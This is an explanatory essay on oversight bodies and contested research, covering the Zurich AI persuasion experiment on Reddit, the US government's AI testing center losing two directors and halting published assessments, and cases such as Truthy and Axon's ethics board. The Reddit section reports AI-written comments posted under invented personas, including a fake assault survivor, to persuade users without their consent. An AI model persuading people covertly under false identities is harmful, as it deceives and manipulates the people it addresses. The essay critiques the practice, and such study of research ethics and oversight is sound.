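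Some people outside conservative media had doubts too. Columbia Journalism Review's *Why did the FCC want to interview journalists in the first place* cites Conor Friedersdorf of *The Atlantic*, who could not see how a study of information needs would help the FCC encourage more diverse media ownership.

### The Reddit persuasion experiment

The Zurich researchers chose the forum r/ChangeMyView, where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Users award a mark called a delta to replies that change their minds, which gave the researchers a ready-made measure of persuasion. Over four months, they posted 1,783 AI-written comments, according to The Decoder.

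The researchers randomly assigned each post to one of three treatments. In the first, the AI model received only the post. In the second, it also received the author's likely gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had inferred from the author's earlier posts. In the third, the researchers used a model they had trained on comments that had earned deltas.

404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reported that the experiment's accounts used invented personal histories. One posed as a sexual assault survivor, another as a trauma counselor, and a third as a Black critic of the Black Lives Matter movement. According to iAfrica, the researchers also falsely told the model that the users had given informed consent. Their draft paper reported that the AI comments were three to six times more persuasive than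 human ones, and that no user had raised concerns that AI might be writing the comments.

The Reddit forum's moderators learned of the experiment only after it had ended, and they told their users in April 2025. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reported that the university at first stood by its approval of the study, though it had warned the lead researcher. Reddit then announced legal demands and banned the accounts used in the experiment, and within days the researchers decided not to publish. The ethics committee said it would review such studies more strictly and consult online communities before future experiments.

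The critics were mostly right about research ethics. The people studied had not agreed to take part. When psychologists deceive people in experiments, those people have usually volunteered for a study of some kind and hear the truth afterwards. Here, the researchers had profiled people from their old posts, and anyone who replied to the supposed assault survivor was responding to an invented trauma. A researcher checked every comment for harmful content before it was posted, but this did not make up for the lack of consent.

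It is less clear whether the team broke the law. According to Retraction Watch, Reddit's chief lawyer said the experiment violated both the site's user agreement and "academic research and human rights norms", but he represented one side of the dispute.

### The cloud-brightening test in Alameda

The University of Washington team did ask the museum aboard the USS *Hornet*, a retired aircraft carrier in Alameda, which agreed to host the test on the ship's flight deck. Newser's *City Scraps Controversial Climate Test* says the spraying was to go on for months or even years.

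But the museum leases its pier from the city, and nobody had told the city about the test. The city halted it and hired consultants, who found that the spray would not harm residents or wildlife. In a late May report, the city manager favoured letting the test continue, but the council unanimously refused on 5 June, as Karlamangla and Flavelle (2024) reported in the *New York Times*.

The City of Alameda's *City statement regarding small-scale atmospheric studies* (2024) gives the council's reasons for blocking the experiment. Members complained that the researchers had not notified the city or the public and had not approached the regional air and water regulators. They also wanted more analysis of the health effects and disliked how close the spraying was to the public, especially young people. Begert (2024), in *California city votes to block solar geoengineering experiment*, quotes an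 apology to the council from Sarah Doherty, the program's director. She said the team had thought it was right to work through the museum, but "We now know that that was an error." By then the sprayer had run for a total of about 20 minutes.

The council had good reason to expect notice of an outdoor experiment on city property. Its safety argument was weaker, because the available evidence supported the researchers. Nobody tested the city's claim that the spraying violated the lease, because the university complied.

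Some opponents would have fought the test even with full advance notice. In *City of Alameda Puts a Stop to the University of Washington's Marine*, Hughes and Rangani (2024) complain about the secrecy, but they also campaign against geoengineering itself (deliberate large-scale intervention in the climate).

### Why earlier review did not help

Each program had gone through some kind of review, or was due to. Samaritans had taken academic advice and completed parts of a privacy assessment. The regulator noted that most of the service's testers were connected to the project and that many were keen for it to succeed. The testers were therefore unlikely to include anyone worried about a stalker.

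The FCC's contractor planned to get approval from its own ethics board and from the White House budget office. The budget office's approval involved two periods for public comment, one of 60 days and one of 30. Wheeler mentioned neither approval in his letters to Congress, so the FCC probably had neither. The FCC did hold the earlier round of comments, but three replies to a notice that few people saw are poor evidence that broadcasters had no objection.

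The Zurich committee came closest to preventing the trouble. It told the researchers that the study would be "exceptionally challenging", 404 Media reported, and anticipated the main complaint by advising them to inform participants as far as possible. The researchers were free to ignore this advice, however, and the committee did not ask the moderators, who could have told it that they would object.

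Most of this review was about whether the work was useful, lawful or safe. Many of the people affected wanted to know why nobody had asked them, and showing that the work was useful, lawful and safe does not answer that. Alameda's council, for example, voted no even though it had a reassuring safety report.

Past approval may also have encouraged sponsors to defend themselves for too long. Samaritans cited its year of testing, and Zurich cited its committee's approval, to people who had not been involved in either.

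### Whether the programs could have continued

All four sponsors could have asked first, though the result would have been a different program.

| Program | Whose agreement was missing | Main objection | Version that might have continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samaritans Radar | People whose tweets it searched | Method | Alerts only about people who had signed up for monitoring |
| FCC newsroom study | Broadcasters, who could not easily refuse | Method at first, then purpose | Surveys of residents, without newsroom interviews |
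| Reddit experiment | Forum users and moderators | Method | Tests on volunteers or on archived posts |
| Alameda spraying test | The city and nearby residents | Mixed | The same test, after notice to the city and regulators |

None of these programs continued in a changed form. The FCC came closest, since for one week it still planned to run a study without the interviews. Critics continued to attack the study even after the FCC dropped the interviews they had complained about, so consent was never the main issue for some of them.

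Nobody ran a similar test of the critics in the other three disputes, but the Reddit moderators made their position fairly clear. They said they had helped more than a dozen research teams and that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had run an acceptable experiment on an offline archive of the forum, according to Administrata's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*.

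Samaritans Radar could probably have survived if it had monitored only people who wanted their friends to watch over them. It would have reached fewer people, and perhaps not the most isolated, who might never have signed up. Consent would not have fixed the false alarms. If the 4% figure was roughly right, the charity also needed a better way to detect distress.

In principle, the Alameda test needed the fewest changes, because the team could have notified the city, residents and regulators before March without altering the experiment. By June it could only apologise, which was worth much less than advance notice. Asking openly might also have led to an earlier refusal, because campaigners against geoengineering would have heard about the request. The researchers would then have lost the site, but they could have looked for another without having suffered a public defeat.

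### What was lost

The Alameda team lost the most data, because it had collected only 20 minutes of data from a test that could have run for years. Samaritans deleted its data from Radar, which had run for nine days, too short a time to learn whether the alerts helped anyone. The charity spent six months consulting people on emotional support online and published the findings in November 2015. Its current ethics policy treats service development and user testing as research, so a project like Radar would now be covered by it.

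The FCC had set aside about $467,000 for the study. Stopping it saved roughly $112,000 but gave up the findings that the rest of the money was meant to produce. Wheeler told Congress that the agency still needed reliable data on how media markets serve the public. Lewis Friedland, who led the literature review behind the study, later argued in *Taking It to the States* (2023) that such opposition holds back research into local information. A private project, the Civic Information Needs Census, builds on his review and surveys communities about the information they need. This is close to the part of the FCC's plan that raised the fewest questions about consent.

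The Zurich researchers dropped their paper, but the experiment was already finished and a draft had circulated, so the main finding became public. The moderators had feared that publication would encourage more covert experiments, while the researchers had argued that people need such findings to defend themselves against AI manipulation. Other scientists know the main finding but have no finished paper with which to check it.

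### The same objection to AI safety research

The objection about consent applies when researchers study people who do not know they are being studied. Much AI safety research does not involve the public. For example, testing whether a model will help with a simulated cyberattack does not require its users' consent.

Research on how people use chatbots resembles Samaritans Radar. To find out how often users become suicidal or come to depend on a chatbot, researchers need real conversations and usually software to flag the worrying ones. These conversations are more private than tweets. Researchers may be tempted to defend their work as Samaritans did, for example by saying that the terms of service allow it, that no staff read the text and that lives are at stake.

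The UK regulator asked Samaritans whether users would expect to be monitored, whether the flags were accurate enough to be fair to the people flagged, and whether anyone had assessed the privacy risks first. These questions would be awkward for such a project too. A line in the terms of service that few users have read is a weak answer to the first. Still, projects that observe people online can survive this kind of criticism, as one university project on social media did after a similar attack.

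Research on manipulation has a harder problem, because asking for consent can spoil the measurement. People who know that a comment may come from a persuasive AI will probably read it more warily, and the people most at risk from manipulation are those who get no warning. Propagandists will not ask for consent, which is a good reason to study the danger, but it does not show that researchers may expose people to it without asking, as the Zurich experiment did.

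The alternatives all give up some realism. Studying archived posts is harmless, but the people who wrote them cannot reply to a new argument, so researchers cannot tell whether it would have changed their minds. Researchers could instead recruit volunteers who agree that some of what they read over the next month may be false or written by AI, and tell them afterwards which parts were. The volunteers would be more suspicious than ordinary users, so the study would probably understate how persuasive the AI is. That error is tolerable in safety research, because an AI that can persuade people who are on their guard is already a concern.

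Pai's point about licenses may also matter for AI. A government institute that asks companies for voluntary access to their models is part of the same government that regulates those companies and buys their products. Some companies may feel unable to refuse, and others may find it useful to claim that they can't.

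## How the US AI testing center lost its director in four days and stopped publishing

The US government has a center that asks AI companies for voluntary access to their models so it can test them. Collin Burns became its director in April 2026 and left the post within the week. The center survived and kept testing. But over the next seven months, Burns's successor resigned, the Commerce Department removed details of the center's agreements with companies from its website, and the center largely stopped publishing its test results.

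### What the center does, under three names

The center is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's agency for measurement and technical standards. Its staff test advanced AI models for abilities that could threaten national security, and NIST gives cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons as examples. They also compare American models with foreign ones and check models from rival countries for backdoors (hidden ways to control a system). The center also has a more political task. It is supposed to help "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments.

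Like Google's council, the center is an advisory body. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, published in July 2026, neither federal officials nor the companies have any legal duty to listen to it. Still, many people rank its technical staff among the best in Washington. Its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, used to lead OpenAI's work on alignment, the problem of getting AI models to do what people intend.

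At President Biden's direction, the Commerce Department created the center in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. The center chaired a task force on testing AI for national security. According to NIST, the task force's first members included the Defense Department, the Energy Department with ten of its national laboratories, and the Department of Homeland Security.

When Donald Trump returned to office in 2025, people close to the institute feared that the new administration would dismiss much of its staff. Jim Secreto, an aide to Biden's commerce secretary, argued in Axios' *How AI safety is dying in government* (2025) that the administration would do better to keep the technical experts even if it wanted a different policy.

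The new commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, kept the institute but renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *AI Safety Institute* page describes it as "Pro-Innovation, Pro-Science". Lutnick complained that people had used national security as a cover for "censorship and regulations", as Mitchell reported, and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators, though the institute had no power to limit anyone. The testing seems to have changed much less than the name, since two people familiar with the center told Transformer that it was still doing the kind of work it had done under Biden.

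In the autumn of 2026 the center got its third and current name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Trump prefers the term "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence", and in early October he announced a "Super Intelligence Force", according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026). The center's name probably changed around 30 September, when NIST last modified its general page on the subject, *Super intelligence* (2017). A congressman still called the center "CAISI" when writing to Lutnick in mid-August, and news agencies were using the new name by 12 October.

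### Burns's four days

Burns had been a researcher at OpenAI and then, from December 2024, at Anthropic. His second employer was the problem. Anthropic had told the Pentagon that it could not use the company's models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In response Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, declared the company a risk to the national security supply chain, and the two sides were fighting in court. (The government was not consistent about this. Mitchell cites an Axios report that the National Security Agency was meanwhile using Anthropic's newest model.)

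MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Taps Chris Fall to Lead CAISI* cites a *Washington Post* report that Burns was asked to resign during those four days, from Monday 20 April to Thursday. Mitchell's unnamed sources gave a milder account, saying he was still going through onboarding when the Commerce Department picked Chris Fall, a former Energy Department official. A Commerce official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said the department had decided to move in a different direction.

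These accounts conflict less than they seem to. A new federal employee can start work on Monday and still be completing paperwork on Thursday. Mitchell's article also ends with a note that an earlier version said Burns would leave the center, wording normally used for someone who has already joined.

The accounts mainly disagree about who made the decision and why. The *Post*'s anonymous sources said the White House made it and linked it to Anthropic. Commerce presented the decision as its own and gave no reason, but did not deny that the White House had objected. The *Post*'s version is more specific and fits the politics of that month, so it is probably closer to the truth. Transformer, several news outlets and at least one member of Congress have since repeated that Burns lasted four days, but this adds little support because most of them seem to have got it from the *Post*.

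There was a reasonable argument against appointing Burns. The center tests models from Anthropic and its competitors, and a director who had just left Anthropic might favour it or appear to. This concern became relevant in June, when the Commerce Department imposed export controls that barred foreigners from using Anthropic's two strongest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The department lifted the controls about two weeks later. Anthropic said at the time that the center's researchers had tested its safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong", according to Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*. If Burns had still been in charge, critics of Anthropic could easily have dismissed that assessment as biased.

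But a conflict of interest can usually be handled more mildly, by having the director stay out of decisions about the former employer. Past work at an AI company can't rule somebody out either, because the center also employs Christiano, and few people know how to test these models without having worked for a company that builds them. No official publicly gave a conflict of interest as the reason. If that was the worry, officials could easily have said so, and it would have sounded better than silence.

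### Whether publicity caused the removal

Publicity could have caused the removal only if it came before the decision. Mitchell's report, the earliest known, appeared on the Thursday itself and already named Fall as the replacement. The *Post*'s article followed on Friday. Neither reporter described an outcry over the appointment, such as a petition or a senator's complaint, and no official has mentioned one.

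Burns's LinkedIn profile listed Anthropic as his employer, so White House officials did not need a journalist to find the connection they "realized" that week. Most likely, Commerce chose a well-qualified researcher and somebody in the White House checked his background too late.

As far as is known, the coverage revealed the director's removal but did not cause it. Officials may have feared a story about a former Anthropic researcher running the government's AI tests and removed the director before anyone could write it, but the only evidence for this is the timing. From outside, such a decision would look the same as an ordinary change of mind about an appointment.

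The coverage did not reverse the removal either. Commerce had a successor ready the same day, and the center's staff could keep working without Burns. Losing a director was a much greater threat to the disinformation board, whose director was its only full-time employee.

### Ending a body and emptying it

The Burns case is therefore a different kind of case, in which the sponsor removes a person but keeps the body. Removing a director need not do much harm by itself, since governments replace directors all the time. It is more serious when the sponsor also takes away other things that make the body useful, such as its members, money, access or freedom to publish. The body can then fairly be described as "emptied", because it still exists but can do little of its job.

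On his first full day back in office in January 2025, Trump dismissed all 15 members of the Cyber Safety Review Board, which investigated the causes of major cybersecurity failures, according to Krebs on Security (2025). By removing every member, the administration could stop the board's work without having to argue that nobody should investigate such failures.

Emptying an oversight body usually takes longer than that, and is harder to notice than closing one. Google and the Department of Homeland Security each had to announce a closure, and reporters could ask why. A sponsor can empty a body in small steps and give innocent explanations, some of which will be true, such as that the appointment was temporary, the web page was out of date, or the report needs a security review.

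An emptied oversight body has an advantage for the public over a closed one, because a later sponsor can put its remaining staff and equipment back to full use. The disadvantage is that people may go on assuming that someone is overseeing the technology. The AI testing center has lost only some of what made it useful since April 2026, so it is at most a partial example of an emptied body.

### A second director leaves

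Fall, the replacement, had strong credentials. He had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term, held senior posts at the Office of Naval Research and spent nearly four years at MITRE, a nonprofit that does technical research for the government. He arrived just as AI testing became a major political issue.

The center had little influence in the June dispute over Anthropic's models. Fall held technical meetings in Washington while Lutnick negotiated abroad, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026). Transformer reported that the center seems to have tested one of the models days before Anthropic took it offline, but that the results had little effect on the decision. The outcome depended far more on a contest among people who could influence the president, including the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the White House chief of staff,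 Susie Wiles.

Fall resigned on Monday 20 July, three months after he started. Johnson reported in *Director of Commerce AI standards office out after three months* that the Commerce Department gave no details. A Commerce official told Axios' *Scoop* that the appointment had always been temporary. That may be so, but the department had not mentioned it in April, when its spokesman introduced Fall as the center's "next Director" and praised his scientific leadership.

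Arvind Raman, a former dean of engineering at Purdue University, became acting director. He ran the center part-time while also leading NIST, a much larger agency that he had headed for only three weeks. Fall was the third testing chief the administration had lost in about twelve months, according to Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year*. Commerce expected to name a permanent director within weeks. Almost sixteen weeks later, on 8 November, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, reported that the post was still empty.

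### How the public assessments stopped

Until the summer of 2026, the center regularly published its findings, at least about Chinese models. In September 2025 it reported security weaknesses in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and on 1 May 2026 it assessed a newer one, DeepSeek V4 Pro. Other researchers and businesses choosing a model could use these reports.

The restrictions began that same month. According to Transformer, the Commerce Department removed, without explanation, a section of its website about the center's agreements to test models from Google, Microsoft and xAI. In an executive order on AI and security signed on 2 June, Trump told the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency to develop a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The NSA's director would decide when to share the results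 with developers and researchers. A week later the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the White House was restricting the center, and the administration stopped it from publishing its model assessments.

The center still released some assessments. On 17 July, NIST (2026) published one of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The center's testers found it potentially harder to hijack or trick than other Chinese models that anyone can download, but warned that users who run such a model on their own computers can get around its safeguards. That month NIST also published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint assessment of another Chinese model with the center's British counterpart.

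Both exceptions concerned foreign models. The order may have applied only to American models, or officials may have exempted these two cases. The public knows the order only from news reports, so it is hard to say which. By early November the Associated Press was reporting simply that the center "has stopped publishing its research". Late that month the center's page still featured the July report on GLM-5.2 as news.

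There is a reasonable case for some secrecy. A detailed account of how a model breaks into a network could help someone do it, and the center's testers see models before most attackers do. This is a much stronger reason to withhold methods and examples than to withhold a general finding, such as that a model's safeguards failed. The center had published findings of that kind in July.

Members of both parties objected. The Associated Press dates the questions from Congress to August, but Senator Budd, a Republican, wrote to two White House officials on 26 June (Budd, 2026). He supported the work on classified testing and asked them to let the center publish "to the extent possible". He appealed to competition as much as safety, arguing that open findings help American researchers and companies and that the reports on DeepSeek had warned businesses away from unsafe Chinese products.

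Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that studies competition with China, wrote to Lutnick on 13 August (Khanna 2026). He asked for an explanation by 1 September of the directors' departures, the deleted agreements and the blocked reports. He also complained that the administration's own AI plan had told the center to study whether Chinese models repeat Communist Party talking points and to publish the results "as appropriate", but its latest evaluations reportedly left this out. In the letter, Khanna describes Fall as resigning in one paragraph and as "ousted" in another, but only the resignation is well supported.

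Unlike most of the cancelled bodies, the center had defenders. MeriTalk notes that Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, wanted to make it a permanent part of NIST, and that OpenAI, one of the companies whose models it tests, asked for more money and support for it. This friendly attention seems to have helped keep the center open, if anyone was thinking of closing it, but it had not visibly brought the assessments back by November.

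### The British institute's change of name

In February 2025, four months before the American institute dropped "safety" from its name, Britain's technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute (UK AISI). He said it would concentrate on criminal misuse and serious threats such as cyberattacks and weapons, and would not focus on bias or free speech. Judged by their names alone, the two institutes seemed to be changing in the same way.

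The British institute, UK AISI, kept publishing, and in July 2026 it reported its own results for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. It gave the models tasks that each tested a particular hacking skill, at four levels of difficulty, and also tested whether they could carry out long attacks on simulated networks without help. Its researchers announced that they would test Kimi K3 in the same way once its developer released it for download.

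Transformer found that the safety documentation for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable listed several vulnerabilities discovered by the British institute and none discovered by the American center. The American center could have reported problems privately, but the public would have no way of knowing, which is a large part of the problem with ending its public reports.

Money explains part of the difference. The Associated Press puts the center's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's. Transformer counts about $15 million for 2026, by adding half of a $10 million loan spread over two years, and says the British institute has almost six times as much money and more than three times the staff. Both comparisons imply a British budget of roughly $80 million to $90 million. But a small budget does not explain why finished assessments would stay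 unpublished, since the center had no more money when it was publishing them.

### Two readings of the move to the White House

In October the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, who directs science and technology policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) attributes this to the news site The Information, which also reported that Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the center six months earlier. That would have been in about April, the month Burns started and left. If that date is right, the White House already had a large say in running the center by the time the reports stopped.

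Two former officials told the Associated Press anonymously that by November, staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Raman was still the acting director, so on paper the center still answered to NIST.

Critics see a loss of independence and worry that political appointees could soften or bury findings that embarrass a favoured company, or use findings to punish a company they dislike. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, hopes for nonpartisan or bipartisan experts in such a role. The Associated Press compares AI testing with car safety, where government researchers crash cars into walls and publish the data. Because the center no longer publishes its assessments, outsiders cannot compare its staff's findings with what the White House announces.

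Others think the move could give the center more weight and perhaps more money. They have a point, because its place in a standards agency did not help the center much in June, when more powerful officials made the decisions. A White House official told The Information that problems coordinating with the Commerce Department had shown that the center's leaders needed to be closer to where the administration decides AI policy. They would also have work to do there, because the administration has not said how it will check that the leading AI companies comply with a voluntary safety pact, under which Trump asked them in September for "tremendous self-policing."

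The British institute still publishes even though it is close to those in power. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, and the interim director appointed in September 2025 came from GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. The US center could gain influence over decisions while the public learns less about its work.

So far there is more evidence for the loss than for the gain. The White House reportedly forced out one director and stopped the assessments before the move. The larger budgets under discussion come from Congress, where one bill would raise the center's funding to $20 million and a draft of another would allow $100 million. The center's new supervisors may also be unable to protect it. Axios reported in June that Cairncross was quarrelling with Bessent over which of them should lead the response to AI, and in October Trump put a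 third man, Jay Clayton, in charge of coordinating AI policy.

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a research group, told Transformer in July that nothing might happen for a while, until "some scary thing happens" and politicians want a much bigger center. In that case, sudden publicity would expand an oversight body rather than end it. By November the public had read a lot about AI agents escaping their makers' control, but the center still had $10 million a year and no permanent director.

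## Why some sponsors gave way and others held

Google closed a whole council over a petition to remove one member, while the US government kept its AI testing center open after losing two directors. The sponsors in these cases faced much the same choice, and comparing what each stood to lose by closing or keeping the body helps show what differed.

### What a sponsor weighs

Let V be the value of the body's future work to its sponsor, K the burden on the sponsor of ending the body, and D the burden of defending it from now on. A sponsor acting in its own interest keeps the body if V + K is greater than D.

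K, the burden of cancelling the body, counts in favour of keeping it. K might include broken contracts, the trouble of finding somebody else to do the work, and complaints from people who wanted the body to continue. D, the burden of defending the body, includes staff time, hostile coverage and damage to the sponsor's other plans. The Pentagon, for example, would have been defending its forecasting market while Congress was deciding whether to fund the office that ran it.

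V covers only what the sponsor gains from the work. A council that talked Google out of a bad face-recognition policy might have done the public a lot of good and still been worth little to Google.

Suppose that V is 2, K is 1, and D is 10 on the first day of an attack. (The numbers are invented and the units arbitrary.) V and K add up to 3, which is less than 10, so the sponsor cancels the body. If the sponsor instead waits thirty days and the story fades, D falls to 2. That is less than 3, so the sponsor keeps the body, even though it has not improved.

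The sponsor may still be right to cancel on the first day. At that point, D covers all the trouble still to come, including the next month's. If 8 of the 10 falls within that month, a sponsor that waits goes through 8 of trouble to save something worth 3. Cancelling on the first day is a mistake only if the sponsor has overestimated D, which is easy to do when the story is all over the newspapers. If D was really 2.5, the sponsor should have kept the body. Paul Wolfowitz had known about the forecasting market for only a few hours when he announced its end, so he can't have had much idea how long the fuss would last.

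In the four cases that began with a pause, the work never restarted. Yet a simple calculation can favor pausing over cancelling. Suppose a pause reduces the sponsor's burden in the first month from 8 to 0.5. The sponsor then bears a total burden of 2.5 to keep something worth 3. Given what happened in the four cases, this calculation must leave something out.

The pause probably lowers V and K, because staff leave and people who relied on the work make other arrangements. Nina Jankowicz, for example, left the disinformation board on the day its pause became public. If V drops to 1 and K to 0.5, the sponsor compares 1.5 with 2 at the end of the month and closes the body after all. Restarting would also give reporters a new story, which could push D back up.

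Nobody outside the sponsor can measure these quantities, so they are easy to fit to a decision after the fact. The comparison is more useful for asking which of the three differed between two cases.

### When waiting makes things worse

The example assumes that attacks fade, but defending the disinformation board seems to have become harder over time. In eight days the opposition grew from a nickname to a threat of legal action by twenty state attorneys general. Two unnamed officials said that by mid-May the board was getting in the way of the department's other work.

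Whether a sponsor gives way depends largely on who is attacking. Editors drop a story when nothing new happens for a few days. A congressional committee or an attorney general can keep it going by demanding documents, holding hearings or suing, because each step gives editors something new to report. Each of DHS's partial explanations of its Disinformation Governance Board had the same effect.

If D rises from 4 to 6 to 9 over three weeks (invented numbers again) while V + K stays at 3, the sponsor's best choice is to give in at once or stop the rise, for instance by publishing the charter. DHS did neither, so it was attacked for three weeks and then lost the board.

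The evidence that the board became a greater burden is weak, however. The officials who said so worked for the department that had just paused it, and they had reason to make that decision sound unavoidable.

### How Truthy outlasted its critics

Truthy was a research project at Indiana University on how ideas, links and hashtags spread on Twitter. Its name came from "truthiness", the comedian Stephen Colbert's word for preferring facts one wishes were true. Filippo Menczer, Alessandro Flammini and their colleagues collected public tweets and mapped how they passed between users. One of their aims was to tell real popular enthusiasm from "astroturf", campaigns posing as grassroots movements. FedScoop reported that the National Science Foundation (NSF), a federal agency that funds academic research, had put $919,917 into the project since 2011.

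The controversy began on 25 August 2014, when the *Washington Free Beacon*, a conservative news site, published an article headlined "Feds creating database to track 'hate speech' on Twitter". Fox News broadcast segments on it within days. Coverage then faded for several weeks, until Ajit Pai attacked the project in the *Washington Post* on 18 October. Pai, the federal communications commissioner whose February op-ed had set off the row over the newsroom study, again argued that the government had no business judging speech.

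Lamar Smith, the Republican chairman of the House science committee, announced an investigation the following Tuesday. He called the grant "worse than a simple misuse of public funds", according to Indiana Public Media. The House majority leader, Kevin McCarthy, joined the critics two days later.

Some complaints were specific. Physics Today's *Media furor confronts NSF-funded study of social-media dynamics* (2014) describes a Fox segment in which an analyst pointed out that Truthy classed #foxnews and #patriots as far right but #democrats as centrist. The *Free Beacon* noted that Menczer publicly supported several progressive groups. Lamar Smith added that social media companies had closed several accounts after Truthy highlighted them.

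The researchers answered that the software ignored politics when it looked for suspicious patterns, and that the project could not close anyone's account. Both sides may have been partly right. The team also studied political polarisation, which required sorting users or hashtags by their politics, and that sorting could have been biased even if the search for fake campaigns ignored politics. Any closed account that had looked automated to the researchers would probably have looked automated to Twitter too.

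Truthy had many defenders, but they were slow to speak up. *The Truth about Truthy* (2014), the team's rebuttal page at the Center for Complex Networks and Systems Research, includes a dated list that shows how support grew. *Columbia Journalism Review* examined the story on 3 September, and Menczer said its reporter was the first from any outlet to speak to him. The political scientist Henry Farrell defended the project in the *Washington Post* on 22 October, and the university issued a statement the next day.

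CRA's *Computing Community Weighs in on “Truthy” Controversy* (2014) reprints a letter that the heads of five computing societies sent to the House committee on 4 November. They argued that the work could help people avoid scams and malware and help governments communicate in disasters, and they asked the committee to consult experts instead of relying on the media's account. They also wrote that the tools were capable of "no political judgements", which is slightly overstated if the Fox analyst described the hashtags correctly.

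Lamar Smith was not persuaded, and six days later he asked the NSF for all its records on the decision to fund Truthy. In a House Science Committee (2014) statement on the request, he acknowledged the argument about disasters but dismissed it. The Association of American Universities objected that his demands for documents would reveal the names of peer reviewers, the scientists who judge grant proposals in confidence. Smith replied that the association wanted to keep information about public money secret, and said he had already agreed to have the reviewers' names blacked out, according to Scientific American (2014).

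The defenders did not stop the attack, but they probably gave the NSF more to lose by withdrawing the money. If the NSF had withdrawn it, it would have offended the leaders of an entire field and many of the universities it exists to fund, and it would have encouraged the committee to go after the next grant.

By 2014 the team had also published peer-reviewed, publicly available papers on Occupy Wall Street, unrest in Turkey and the use of tweets to predict elections and stock prices. This openness helped Farrell, who wrote that a few moments on the project's website were enough to see that it was harmless. Critics used the material too, and the researchers complained that they took bits of text and figures out of context. In November the team merged its two websites because having two seemed to be confusing people.

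Only the NSF or the university could have ended the project quickly. A committee chairman can demand documents and put pressure on the people involved, but he can't cancel a grant himself, and Pai worked for a different agency.

The newsroom study belonged to Pai's own agency, whose chairman was able to drop it within weeks. The newsroom study and Truthy are the closest thing to a controlled comparison among these cases, because Pai made much the same argument against both, eight months apart. But they also differed in other ways. The newsroom study had not begun, and broadcasters could not easily have refused to take part. Truthy used public tweets and had received its first grant more than three years earlier, so most of the money had presumably been spent.

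The computing societies wrote in support of Truthy 71 days after the first article. If the NSF had decided to end the project as fast as the Pentagon acted in 2003, their letter would have come too late. Truthy had time to collect allies because nobody who could end it was in a hurry. The Indiana group carried on, and its Observatory on Social Media later grew out of the project.

### How Axon's board used publicity

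The AI ethics board at Axon, the Arizona company that makes Tasers and police body cameras, created much of its own publicity. Its twelve members included academics, lawyers, activists and former police officials, and it had advised the company for about four years. Axon did not have to take the board's advice and sometimes refused. But the company had kept face recognition off its body cameras on the board's recommendation, and had withdrawn a tool for collecting data from social media.

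By the spring of 2022, Axon's AI ethics board had spent more than a year on a proposal to arm drones with Tasers. Axon wanted to try them in a narrow set of cases where a drone might save an officer from having to fire a gun. The board voted 8–4 against even this trial and was starting to write a public report on its reasons when a gunman attacked an elementary school in Uvalde, Texas.

Less than ten days later, on 2 June, Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, announced that the company was developing Taser drones for schools and other public places. He compared them to fire sprinklers. The board had never considered such a use. Its former chair, Barry Friedman, told The Markup (*Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones*, 2023) that he had "begged" Smith not to go public without consulting the board, as its operating principles required.

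Nine of the twelve members resigned on 6 June. Their letter, the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), described the vote and listed earlier occasions when Axon had listened. They wrote that they had all joined knowing they were "advisory only", but that this was more than they could tolerate. The same day, Fronteras Desk's *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign* reported that the company was pausing the project. Rick Smith said he had meant to start a conversation, and that the discussion gave Axon a deeper appreciation of the issues.

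The digital rights group EFF (2022) credited both the board and members of the public who had complained online. One of EFF's lawyers was among the nine. Nobody can separate the two groups' effects, because everything happened within four days. But unlike ordinary critics, the board members knew what Axon had proposed in private and could say that the company had broken its own rule. Nobody could accuse them of being hostile to Axon from the start, since they had worked with it for years.

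The resignations made the drone harder to defend. Publicity was the board's main power, because it could not bind the company by vote and did not control any money. Alessandro Acquisti had also resigned publicly from Google's council in 2019, but that council had not met, so he had no inside knowledge or broken promise to report.

However, Axon's board could use resignation as leverage only once, and it did not recover. That September the company introduced a new advisory council, led by an Axon executive vice president, to advise on a limited number of products each year. A year later The Markup could find no public reports by the new council, and the old board's reports seemed to have been removed from Axon's website. Axon could replace the board on its own, without a law or anyone's consent.

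The pause on the drone was also temporary. In January 2023 the former members published a report recommending, among other things, that a human should make every decision to use force. By April Axon was again describing robots with "less-lethal" weapons as a longer-term opportunity, and in July it bought Sky-Hero, a Belgian maker of drones for the military and police. Some investors objected, including the Jubitz Family Foundation, which promotes nonviolence. The foundation proposed that Axon stop developing Taser drones and complained that the company had sought no meaningful advice before its announcement. Axon replied that drones could have replaced lethal force in 57% of fatal police shootings, but did not share the analysis. It said then that it had not shipped an armed drone to anyone.

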